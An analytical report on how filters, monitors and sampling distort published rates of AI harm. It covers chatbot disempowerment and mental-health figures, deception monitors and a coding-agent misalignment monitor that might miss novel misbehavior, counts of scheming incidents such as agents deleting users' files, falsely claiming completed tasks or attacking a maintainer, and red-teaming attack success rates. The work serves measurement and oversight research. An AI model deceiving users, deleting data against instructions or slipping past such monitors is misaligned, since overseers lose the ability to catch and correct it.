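Opus gave the same rating as the person in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is weak evidence that the rate of severe cases is accurate, because errors of one level include confusing moderate cases with severe ones. By Anthropic's figures, about 1 conversation in 245 had moderate reality distortion potential, or some 6,100 in the sample. If Opus had rated one in ten of those severe instead, the severe count would have risen by about 610, an increase of more than 50%.

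### Correcting the reported rate

If Haiku missed 11.70% of the severe cases in the main sample, it kept 88.3%, so the corrected rate is 0.076% divided by 0.883, or about 0.086%. That is about 1,290 conversations instead of 1,140. The corrected rate lies outside the confidence interval, so even this modest loss shifts the estimate by more than the sampling error. The corrected rate estimates the rate Opus would have found if it had read every conversation, which may still differ from the true rate.

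The correction assumes that Haiku lost the same share of cases in ordinary traffic as in rated conversations, and the same share of severe cases as of moderate and severe cases combined. The severity assumption probably makes the correction too large, since Haiku lost a smaller share of cases at higher severity. The traffic assumption may make it too small. The table shows how the result changes with the share of severe cases that Haiku kept.

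| Severe cases kept by the filter | Corrected rate | Severe cases missed | Missed cases per 10,000 discarded |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 0.080% | 60 | 0.4 |
| 88.3% | 0.086% | 151 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 0.109% | 489 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 0.152% | 1,140 | 8.2 |

The discarded conversations matter so much because there are 1,389,164 of them (last column), over 12 times as many as Opus read. If one in every 10,000 were a severe case that Haiku missed, the count would rise by 139, or 12%. Even if Haiku had missed half of all severe cases, a reader who checked 1,000 discarded conversations at random would have about a 44% chance of finding none.

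The study's main claim, that severe reality distortion potential occurs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, would hold even if the filter's loss were as high as 24%, twice the measured loss. Filtering is therefore unlikely to change the order of magnitude, but it could change the second digit. The study cautions against treating its rates as high-precision estimates.

#### False positives

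Sharma and colleagues suggest that the filter may also have improved the results by removing conversations that Opus would have wrongly rated severe. They did not test this, but it is plausible. If Opus wrongly rated 0.05% of harmless conversations severe, it would produce about 750 false positives across the whole sample and about 55 among the 110,233 conversations it read. The benefit would be smaller if Opus made most of its mistakes on the same conversations that Haiku flagged.

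The 50 human-labelled conversations are too few to establish how often Opus makes false positives. Even if Opus had made no false positives on 50 random harmless conversations, its false positive rate could still be almost 6%. At a rate of only 1% on the conversations Haiku passed, Opus would produce about 1,100 false positives, enough to account for nearly the entire severe count.

This possibility also affects the correction. Some of the conversations that Opus marked and Haiku discarded may have been harmless and rightly discarded, and others may have involved malicious users, whom the study was meant to exclude. Dividing by 0.883 would add all of these back into the count. A person could check by reading those conversations. Users share the text of a conversation when they rate it, and a person had already labeled some of the rated ones for the study.

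#### Changes over time

The paper also uses rated conversations to study trends, because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. In a sample of more than 500,000, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. These rates are shares of the conversations that users chose to rate, and users may have changed which conversations they rate.

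Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in one month, of which 500 are complaints about simple failures and 20 are disempowering. If a better model halves the complaints, the share of disempowering conversations rises from 2% to 2.7%, although there are still only 20 of them. The paper mentions this possibility among others. In its data, the rate also rose within high-risk topics, so a shift in topics cannot explain the whole trend, but complaints about failures could have fallen within those topics too.

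### OpenAI's mental health figures

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 cover many more people but give much less detail. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These figures can't be added together because one person can fall into several categories. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly users, which makes 0.15% about 1.2 million people and 0.07% about 560,000.

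OpenAI explains in a footnote that detecting a useful share of unsafe conversations means accepting some false positives. It doesn't give the detector's precision or recall, the sample size or a confidence interval. It also doesn't say whether the percentages are raw shares of flagged users or are corrected for false positives and missed cases.

These omissions matter because the same flagged share can correspond to very different true rates. Multiplying the flagged share by the precision gives the share of users correctly flagged, and dividing that by the recall adds back those the detector missed:

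true rate = flagged share × precision / recall.

If the 0.15% is a raw flagged share, the following combinations are all possible.

| Precision | Recall | True rate | Weekly users affected |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 50% | 0.27% | 2.2 million |
| 60% | 60% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| 20% | 80% | 0.04% | 0.3 million |

False positives inflate a count of users proportionally more than a count of messages, because genuine signs cluster in the messages of a few people while false flags are spread across many. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 20,000 and each person sends 20 messages a week. The false flags would make up about 0.005% of messages, which is small beside OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. But about 0.1% of unaffected users would have at least one false flag that week, equal to two-thirds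 of the 0.15% figure for users.

OpenAI published other measures of quality, but they concern the chatbot's replies and do not show how well the detector finds people in distress. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. The newer model scored between 91% and 97% on automated tests that used deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

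The announcement also reports that an update reduced undesirable responses in real traffic by 65% to 80%, depending on the category. This comparison can be more reliable than the prevalence figures. If the detector selects conversations by what users write, it should miss about the same share of them with either model, so its misses have little effect on the percentage reduction. The comparison still depends on whether the grader treats both models' replies alike.

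OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop, and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. A later figure of 0.10% would therefore not show that suicidal planning had become less common among users.

#### Outside criticism

Researchers outside the companies have objected to figures based only on automatic labels. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about proportions that come from language models, and call for manual review and open methods. They also want companies to share anonymized records of harmful and borderline events with independent researchers.

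The researchers' own data consisted of 391,562 messages donated by 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. More than 45% of the messages showed signs of delusions. Because every participant had reported harm, the logs cannot be used to estimate how common such harm is. They could help test a filter, since one that discards many of these conversations clearly misses serious cases, though one that catches them all might still miss milder cases.

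A measured rate also depends on how researchers define the harm. Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which participants expressed suicidal or self-harm thoughts, about 0.02% of the total. OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT messages in general is 0.05%, more than twice as high, even though Moore's participants had all reported harm. The two groups used different definitions and detectors, and Moore's 19 participants are too few for a firm comparison. But the difference suggests that neither figure is very informative unless readers know how messages were counted.

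### Monitors with published error rates

Some deployment reports do publish error rates for their monitors, the automatic detectors that developers run on their models' output. An early example is OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which accompanied the model's release. The monitor checked the models' written reasoning for signs of deception, such as a false claim to have completed a task. It flagged about 4.8% of responses by an older model, o3, and 2.1% of those by gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84% on an internal dataset of deceptive and honest conversations.

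The precision measured on the internal dataset may not hold for real traffic, because precision depends on how common deception is, and the internal dataset may have contained much more of it. If these error rates did hold, the formula for the true rate would give 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking, almost the same as the flagged shares.

If half of the dataset's conversations had been deceptive, the monitor's published precision of 81% and recall of 84% would mean that it wrongly flagged about 20% of honest conversations. In real traffic, it flagged at most 4.8% of all responses. So either deception was fairly rare in the dataset too, or honest responses are easier to recognize in real traffic.

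If 5% of the dataset was deceptive, the monitor's false positive rate would be about 1%. The results below assume that this rate and the 84% recall also hold in real traffic.

| | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Responses flagged | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Responses truly deceptive | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Precision of the monitor | 79% | 51% |

On these assumptions, half of the flags on the newer model would be false alarms, and deception would have fallen by a factor of 3.5 instead of the published 2.3. The share of deceptive conversations in the test dataset is therefore worth publishing along with precision and recall, so that readers can calculate the false positive rate.

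OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports recall by severity for a monitor that rates misaligned behavior by coding agents inside the company from 0 to 4. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so the monitor filters what they see. The monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of runs on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as severity 3, and in 69% of runs on 63 transcripts that OpenAI considered borderline.

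The result for clear cases rests on only 21 transcripts. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each, but repeated runs do not add new kinds of misbehavior. Even a monitor that caught all of 21 randomly chosen cases could still miss up to 13% of such cases in general. If OpenAI found the 21 transcripts through earlier monitoring, the measured recall would also be too high, because the sample would lack cases that monitors tend to miss.

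To test how the monitor might handle misbehavior that nobody had anticipated, OpenAI then removed the description of one category at a time from the monitor's instructions and reran it on examples from that category. The monitor still rated 95% of severity-3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3 or above. If a new kind of serious misbehavior appeared, more than half of the cases might therefore never reach a person, even though the monitor would rate most of them at least 2. OpenAI writes that it is developing further stages to forward unusual transcripts with lower ratings.

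#### Grading every conversation

A filter saves money, but a developer can do without one even when analyzing more than a million conversations. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, nearly as many as Sharma and colleagues sampled, and had a strong reasoning model grade the responses directly.

The sample was still selective in other ways. It included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with file attachments. According to the paper, its rates best describe this part of the traffic. If someone discussed suicide in a temporary chat because it felt more private, that conversation would be missing from the sample, just as if a filter had discarded it.

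Grading every response also exposes the result to more false positives. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, appeared in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4. A grader that wrongly flagged 36 harmless responses per 100,000 could produce that whole figure. The authors describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect. Checking that a grader's error rate is below that level would take a very large number of harmless responses.

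### Privacy and human audits

The most direct way to check these studies would be for people to read some of the conversations, including discarded ones. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) did this when selecting mental health conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's public test set for medical chatbots, where privacy is no obstacle. Claude Opus 4.8 first sorted the conversations by relevance. Three licensed clinicians then read every conversation it had marked relevant or borderline, mixed in random order with 150 it had rejected, without knowing which were which. A different model then searched the remaining rejected conversations, and the clinicians reviewed the ones it found in a second blinded round.

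The same procedure would not work for rare harms in private chats. If Haiku missed 1.1 severe cases per 10,000 discarded conversations, a sample of 150 would have less than a 2% chance of containing one. People would need to read tens of thousands of conversations, nearly all harmless and some intimate, so the privacy objection to an audit on that scale is strong. Sharma and colleagues used only automatic classifiers to process the main sample so that no person read the raw conversations.

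This argument is weaker against an automatic audit. Opus had already read 110,233 private conversations for the study, and it could have read a random 100,000 of those Haiku discarded under the same rules. Opus would be expected to mark about 11 of the 100,000 as severe if Haiku had kept 88.3% of severe cases, and about 82 if Haiku had kept only half. The audit would test the filter on ordinary traffic instead of rated conversations, and would cost roughly as much as the original grading. Its result would still depend on Opus's verdicts being correct.

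People could check those verdicts on conversations that users have agreed to share, as the authors did with 50. Checking a few hundred more, including some that Haiku discarded, would give a better idea of Opus's errors without anyone reading private chats. It would remain unclear whether people who share their conversations resemble those who do not.

Researchers can also use public conversations, which are especially useful to those outside AI companies. Williams and colleagues had OpenAI's newer models answer messages from 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the resulting misbehavior rates with those later found in real traffic. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The WildChat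 estimates are too inaccurate to give precise rates, but anyone can hire experts to read the conversations, including those a filter discards.

OpenAI protects privacy by removing identifying details from real conversations before grading them, which can distort the results. When GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor, OpenAI suspected that this step had created false positives and might have affected the two models differently. For instance, a grader might mistake a correct name for an invention if the original mention has been deleted from the conversation.

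Human judgment is also imperfect. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compared an AI fact-checker with people, and they agreed on 75% of claims. When OpenAI staff examined the disagreements, they found that the AI tended to correctly identify more errors than the people had. An audit should therefore use several readers and report how often they disagree, particularly when they are judging something as subjective as whether a chatbot has distorted someone's values.

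A developer can still publish a detector's error rates despite these difficulties. A table of precision, recall and sample sizes contains no information about any user, and OpenAI has already released such figures for its deception monitor. Publishing them for the mental health detector would narrow the range of possible rates.

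## Counts of AI incidents gathered from news and social media

Researchers outside AI companies rarely see private conversations, so many count incidents that people describe in public. They don't know how many incidents occurred or how often people used the same systems without trouble, whereas a company that samples its own traffic at least knows how many conversations it started with.

One of the largest such counts is *Scheming in the wild*, by Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of an AI system's user or developer. They also count "scheming-related" behavior, which may be only covert or only misaligned, as when a coding agent openly deletes files against instructions.

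### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a term for scheming, such as "reward hacking", or for a shocked reaction, such as "yikes", and include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. A fast, low-cost model then rated each post's relevance as none, low, medium or high, with instructions to rate borderline posts higher. Claude Opus 4.6 read the posts that passed, including their images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Finally, the researchers merged posts about the same event.

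| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts passed by the cheap model | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts scored 5 or higher | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

The total depends heavily on the cutoff. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which means clear evidence with some weakness, such as a partial transcript or a minor misdeed. A cutoff of 6 would leave 182. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and published a blog post attacking the maintainer who rejected it.

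Merging removed 197 posts, more than half of them about a single event in which an agent deleted a user's emails. The method sometimes combined separate incidents and sometimes counted the same incident more than once. Software combined six unrelated cases of Claude deleting data, which a later review separated. The same review split five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, although the paper describes two as concerning one database deletion, two as concerning one erased codebase, and the fifth as a roundup. These errors are small compared with what the earlier stages may have lost.

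### Filters that come before any model

An incident must pass several filters before a report of it reaches a model. First, someone has to notice it. This is a particular problem for a study of covert behavior, because the search can find only cases where concealment failed.

The person must then decide to post about it on X. Developers often work under confidentiality rules, and less technical users may not realize that anything unusual has happened. According to Eastern Eye (2026), software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026 by the Centre's ongoing project, the Loss of Control Observatory.

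The search also skips posts with neither a screenshot nor a link, and the instructions to Opus require a score of 0 for any post without a transcript. Finally, a post has to match the published search terms, which are in English and include "delete" and "destroy" but not "wipe". The search could therefore miss a post that said only "Claude wiped my photos", even with a screenshot attached.

These losses multiply. Suppose users notice half of all incidents, post 2% of those on X, attach a screenshot to 60% of the posts and use a matching word in 80% of those. Then 48 of 10,000 incidents would reach the cheap model, and improving that model could not recover the other 9,952. The researchers think the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate they measured, but say they cannot tell by how much.

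### What the validation tested

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts on the same 0-to-9 scale as the models. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts' scores had a kappa of 0.70 with each other. Opus's scores had a kappa of 0.77 with the experts' consensus, the highest of the nine models tested.

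This is good evidence that Opus applies the scale much as an expert would, though it doesn't show that Opus is more accurate than a person. The consensus was usually the average of two people's scores, which is less noisy than either person's score and so easier to agree with. The researchers also used the same 52 posts to choose the best of nine models, which tends to make the chosen model look better than it is.

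Fifty-two posts are also too few to measure a low false-positive rate, and even a low rate matters here because only about one in 205 of the posts Opus read scored 5 or higher. If Opus wrongly gave such a score to one unsuitable post in 400, about half of the 895 reports would be false.

The test covered only scoring, so it did not measure how many credible posts the cheap model had already discarded. The paper's appendices contain no estimate of that number, and neither does its limitations section, which discusses fake screenshots, the reliance on X, under-reporting by users and the difficulty of telling scheming from malfunction. The researchers told the cheap model to favor recall, but that instruction does not show how many credible posts it kept.

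The paper describes the posts that passed using the wording of the "high" relevance rating, which suggests that the pipeline dropped posts rated "medium". The medium rating was for specific, concerning behavior with limited evidence or context. Opus could give a 5 to a post with only partial evidence, so some of the medium posts might have counted as incidents.

The cheap model discarded 3,208,530 posts, so even a low rate of misses would matter.

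| Credible reports per 10,000 discarded posts | Reports missed | Total with the 895 found | Share the cheap model kept |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 32 | 927 | 97% |
| 1 | 321 | 1,216 | 74% |
| 5 | 1,604 | 2,499 | 36% |

The posts that passed contained about 49 credible reports per 10,000, so assuming one per 10,000 among the discarded posts is not extreme. The 321 extra reports would probably amount to 250 to 290 separate incidents, depending on how many described the same events. Having Opus grade a random sample of the discarded posts would show which row is closest to the truth.

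### The 4.9-fold rise

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. The cheap model's misses do not affect this ratio if it missed the same share of credible posts in both periods.

An increase in posts about AI probably doesn't explain the whole rise in incidents. The researchers found that posts that passed the cheap model increased 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction increased 1.3-fold. If incidents had grown only as fast as the posts that passed the cheap model, they would have risen from 65 to about 112. The actual rise was larger, and statistical tests show that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

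The comparison therefore rules out a general increase in complaints as the whole explanation. But it doesn't explain why the share of posts containing credible evidence rose from 0.2% in the first period to 0.6% in the last.

One possibility is that different people were posting. A developer's full log gives Opus more evidence than a joke with a cropped image. If the share of complaints with good enough evidence rose from 20% to 57%, that alone would explain the gap between 1.7 and 4.9. Because most incidents scored exactly 5, slightly better screenshots could move many posts over the threshold.

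The products also changed. OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents, appeared in November 2025, and several companies released new coding agents during the study. An agent with access to someone's files can delete them, unlike a chatbot without that access. The count could therefore rise because people gave AI systems more to do, even if the systems misbehaved no more often per task.

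The wording of users' posts may also have changed. If users learned to describe a failure as "lying" or "ignoring instructions", more of their posts would match the search and pass the screening model. If those two filters together caught 40% of credible posts in October and 80% in March, the count would double with no change in AI behavior.

Each row below would produce the same 4.9-fold rise. The figures are hypothetical.

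| Use of AI agents | Share of incidents that reach the final count | Incidents per use |
|---:|---:|---:|
| unchanged | unchanged | × 4.9 |
| × 2 | × 1.5 | × 1.6 |
| × 4.9 | unchanged | unchanged |
| × 3 | × 2 | × 0.8 |

In the last row, the count rises almost fivefold even though AI agents become safer per use. The researchers acknowledge that wider adoption or changes in reporting could explain their result, and that their method cannot reliably track models' tendency to scheme.

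Later figures from the observatory also show how much a trend depends on its starting point. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June. That is about ten a day, the same rate as in the study's last 32 days. Growth at the study's estimated rate of 47% a month would have produced around 1,900 incidents in July. Either the rapid growth stopped, or the posting or counting of incidents changed.

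### Databases built from news reports

Most public incident databases rely on journalists instead of social media users. The two best known are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into such a database as a funnel. The harm must be detectable, someone must attribute it to AI and record it, the record must reach someone who reports it, and the database must pick up the report and classify it as within scope.

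News coverage favors harms that are sudden, visible and clearly connected to AI, such as a fatal crash involving a driverless car. A credit-scoring model that disadvantages certain neighborhoods may never produce a single event for a journalist to write about. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives emotional dependency and subtle persuasion as examples of slow harms that databases built from news reports probably undercount. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' financial disclosures, notes that large, English-speaking companies are overrepresented.

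The strength of this selection can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes two opposing effects. Public interest in AI leads to more reports, which can make incidents appear to increase with use. But as AI becomes routine, individual failures attract less coverage. Together, these effects could bias the measured trend upward or downward.

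The databases also collect incidents very differently. Volunteers submit most of the AI Incident Database's material, and 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of its submissions by the time of Mengesha and colleagues' study. Human editors then decide what counts as an incident. The OECD monitor groups news articles automatically and uses language models to classify them. It may list one event several times, because it can treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events. When the study was done, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm.

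#### One incident or many

Editors also have to decide how much to put in one entry. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses a Dutch scandal in which authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of fraud. An editor could record one incident or one for each family. The OECD monitor recorded *Scheming in the wild*, a study with nearly 700 cases, as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (OECD, 2026).

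Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and their results show how much this choice can affect a trend.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated harms described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| OECD entries on individual cases, without duplicates | 1 | 3 |

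The wide range for 2025 comes mainly from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on users with suicidal thoughts and one about chatbot personas designed to promote harm. Depending on the row, the problem appears to have grown threefold, sixfold, almost tenfold or at least 5,000-fold.

#### Selection by disclosure

Lists compiled from company documents have a similar weakness. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the AI evaluation organization METR, contains 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR took 24 of them from public documents, and 21 of those came from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic's large share reflects which company publishes detailed accounts more than whose models misbehave most. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or did not report.

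Companies may know of many more cases than they publish. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Those incidents may not meet the definitions used in public lists, so the totals are not directly comparable.

*Scheming in the wild* found that only a small fraction of the incidents it collected from X were in the AI Incident Database. This supports the researchers' argument that news coverage misses technical failures with no obvious victim. The count from X may also be incomplete, but the overlap between separately compiled lists can help estimate how many incidents both missed.

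### A test against mandatory crash reports

Driverless cars offer a rare chance to compare news-based counts with a fuller record. California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database.

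The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers then used each record separately to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The labels matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

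kappa = (15.3% − 9.7%) / (100% − 9.7%) = 0.062.

A kappa of 0.062 is almost no agreement, so the database would have been a poor guide to whether reported collisions in California were becoming more or less frequent.

Part of the disagreement came from the method. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, and the researchers labelled those months "no evidenced occurrence". The state's record had at least one collision every month, so the labels could not match in those 46. In the other 39 months they matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance, which is still weak agreement but better than the overall kappa suggests.

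The two records also covered somewhat different events. The database series apparently included Tesla vehicles under human supervision and incidents outside California, since the researchers mention removing these only in a later analysis. The state's reports include minor collisions that few journalists would cover. A news-based count might follow serious crashes more closely than it follows collisions in general, but this comparison does not test that.

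### A count without a denominator

Even a complete list of crashes would not show whether driverless cars were becoming safer. For that, an evaluator has to divide the crashes by the miles driven. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that a doubling of reported harms could mean more frequent failures, better detection, better reporting or simply twice as much use. The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

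recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded.

The number of incidents in a database depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm (the harm rate), and what share of harms the database records. Dividing the count by the amount of use doesn't correct for unrecorded harms. If a database records only 5% of harms, its rate per use will be 20 times too low, even if the amount of use is known exactly.

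Abraham and colleagues found that the number of driverless-car incidents in the database stayed nearly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. They take this as a sign that growing use kept the count from falling. But the decline in the rate was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27), and the incidents still came from news coverage.

Few uses of AI have a denominator for harm rates as clear as miles driven is for self-driving cars. Nobody records how many deepfakes people make or how many hiring decisions AI influences. In healthcare, Santoro lists three possible denominators: every output of an AI system, every clinical decision it informs, and every patient visit in which it is active. Each would give a different rate for the same harms.

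Dividing the X study's 698 incidents by the 3.4 million posts collected gives 0.02%, but this is not a useful rate either, because the search selected posts containing words associated with trouble. A useful denominator would be the number of tasks people gave to AI agents, including those that went well and that nobody posted about. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they cannot get this number with their method.

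The OECD notes on its monitor's website that AI incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share helps separate incident coverage from the general growth in AI reporting. It does not measure harm per use, because more stories about AI investment would lower the share without making any system safer.

Researchers can try to estimate use when no direct measure exists, as Mengesha and colleagues did for conversations in which people in the United States sought support about suicide or self-harm.

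| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with an inadequate response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

By these estimates, total harm rose while the risk per conversation fell by almost half, and a count of incidents alone would have shown only the rise in harm.

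The estimates rest on strong assumptions. The researchers applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to every month and to other companies' chatbots. Their figures for the share of inadequate responses came from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so the entire fall in the rate comes from those tests. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave a 59% weight to use rising while harm per conversation fell, and 32% to no clear classification.

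## Red-teaming and benchmark tests

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system misbehave so that its developer can find weaknesses before other people do. Human experts may write the prompts, or another model may generate thousands of them. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that evaluators run on many models. Unlike incident counts, both methods give a failure rate with a known denominator. However, the evaluator sets that denominator by choosing which prompts to create and keep, rather than by sampling from an existing population of real conversations.

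The number of prompts tested can change the measured rate even when the model stays the same. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) built software that generates test prompts and ran it on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI (*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*). It found 47 confirmed weaknesses with a limit of 1,000 prompts (4.7 per 100) and 49 with a limit of 2,000 (about 2.5 per 100). The rate fell by almost half because doubling the limit raised the count by only two.

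Evaluators also filter their tests. They may keep only prompts that have already caused failures, drop items whose correct label is unclear, or show experts only the responses that a classifier has flagged.

### What an attack success rate measures

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a grader judges to have produced the unwanted behavior. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading, because studies generally count goals, not attacks. A goal is a harmful request, such as asking for help with a phishing website. If a tester makes 50 attempts at one goal and one succeeds, a study may count that goal as a success, although only 2% of the attempts worked.

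The number of attempts therefore has a large effect on the rate. If each attempt at a goal independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

An attack that succeeds on 1% of single attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a paper that compared its new attack method with an established one. The paper reported success rates of 89% for the new method and 31% for the established one, but the 89% came from selecting among 392 responses to each request and the 31% from a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical study that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

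Selecting one of the 392 responses was also a filter before grading. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and the grader judged only that one. This raises the success rate compared with grading a random response, because the selected response determines the result for the whole request. But it can miss successes if the scoring model picks the wrong response. Chouldechova and colleagues measured that loss in a similar experiment by letting the grader choose from all the responses. The success rate was only modestly higher, so the scoring model had missed few successes.

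An evaluator can't convert a single-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate without knowing how failures are spread across requests. The table shows two hypothetical models with the same average failure rate.

| | Success rate with 1 attempt | Success rate with 50 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every request succeeds 2% of the time | 2% | 64% |
| 2% of requests always succeed, the rest never | 2% | 2% |

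Either column could be the right one to report, depending on how many attempts a real attacker would make. Readers can learn almost nothing by comparing a figure from one column with a figure from the other.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often repeated attempts succeed without any attack method. They sent 160 plain requests to a version of Llama 2, an older model from Meta, and collected 50 responses to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study of 17 attack methods had reported success rates on the same model of 88% for the best method and below 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but some of the attack methods' reported success may have come from the number of attempts.

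One proposal sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. First, the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, so each study has to state what counts as success, which distribution of requests it covers and what the attacker may do. Second, the prompts and the grader must measure those quantities accurately. Neither condition applies to red-teaming that only collects examples of bad behavior, since one real example is enough to prove a weakness exists.

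### Tests built from past failures

Prompts that have caused failures help developers check whether an update fixed those failures. In October 2025, OpenAI published results for two new tests of this kind alongside an update to ChatGPT's default model. One covers emotional reliance on the chatbot, and the other users with possible delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI built both around cases that its existing models did not handle well, so it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The table compares these tests with two of the eleven older ones in the same set.

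| Test | Failures, August model | Failures, October model | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mental health (new) | 72.7% | 7.4% | −90% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 49.3% | 2.4% | −95% |
| Self-harm intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | −47% |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% | +12% |

None of the older tests showed a fall of more than 58%. The update was meant to improve replies to people in distress, so a large improvement on the new tests is not surprising. But OpenAI put the reduction in undesirable responses at 65% to 80%, less than the 90% and 95% on the new tests. Some of the difference may come from how OpenAI chose the test cases.

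Cases selected for an extreme result tend to have a less extreme result the next time, because luck played some part in the first one. This statistical effect is called regression to the mean. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a set of recorded failures includes prompts that the model usually handles well.

Suppose an old model has a 50% chance of failing on each of 1,000 hard prompts and a 2% chance on each of 9,000 easy ones. In one run it fails 500 hard prompts and 180 easy ones, for an overall failure rate of 6.8%. The developer makes a test from the 680 prompts it failed. A new model has the same overall failure rate and also has 1,000 hard prompts, but only half of them are the same as the old model's.

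| | Failure rate on the 680 selected prompts |
|---|---:|
| Old model, original run | 100% |
| Old model, second run | 37% |
| New model | 20% |

The new model looks much safer than the old one, although the two are equally safe over the full 10,000 prompts. Rerunning the old model removes only part of this bias. The drop from 100% to 37% reflects luck in the original run. The further drop to 20% occurs because the developer selected prompts that were hard for the old model in particular. The test also contains only about 10 of the 500 prompts that are hard for the new model but easy for the old one, so it would miss most new weaknesses.

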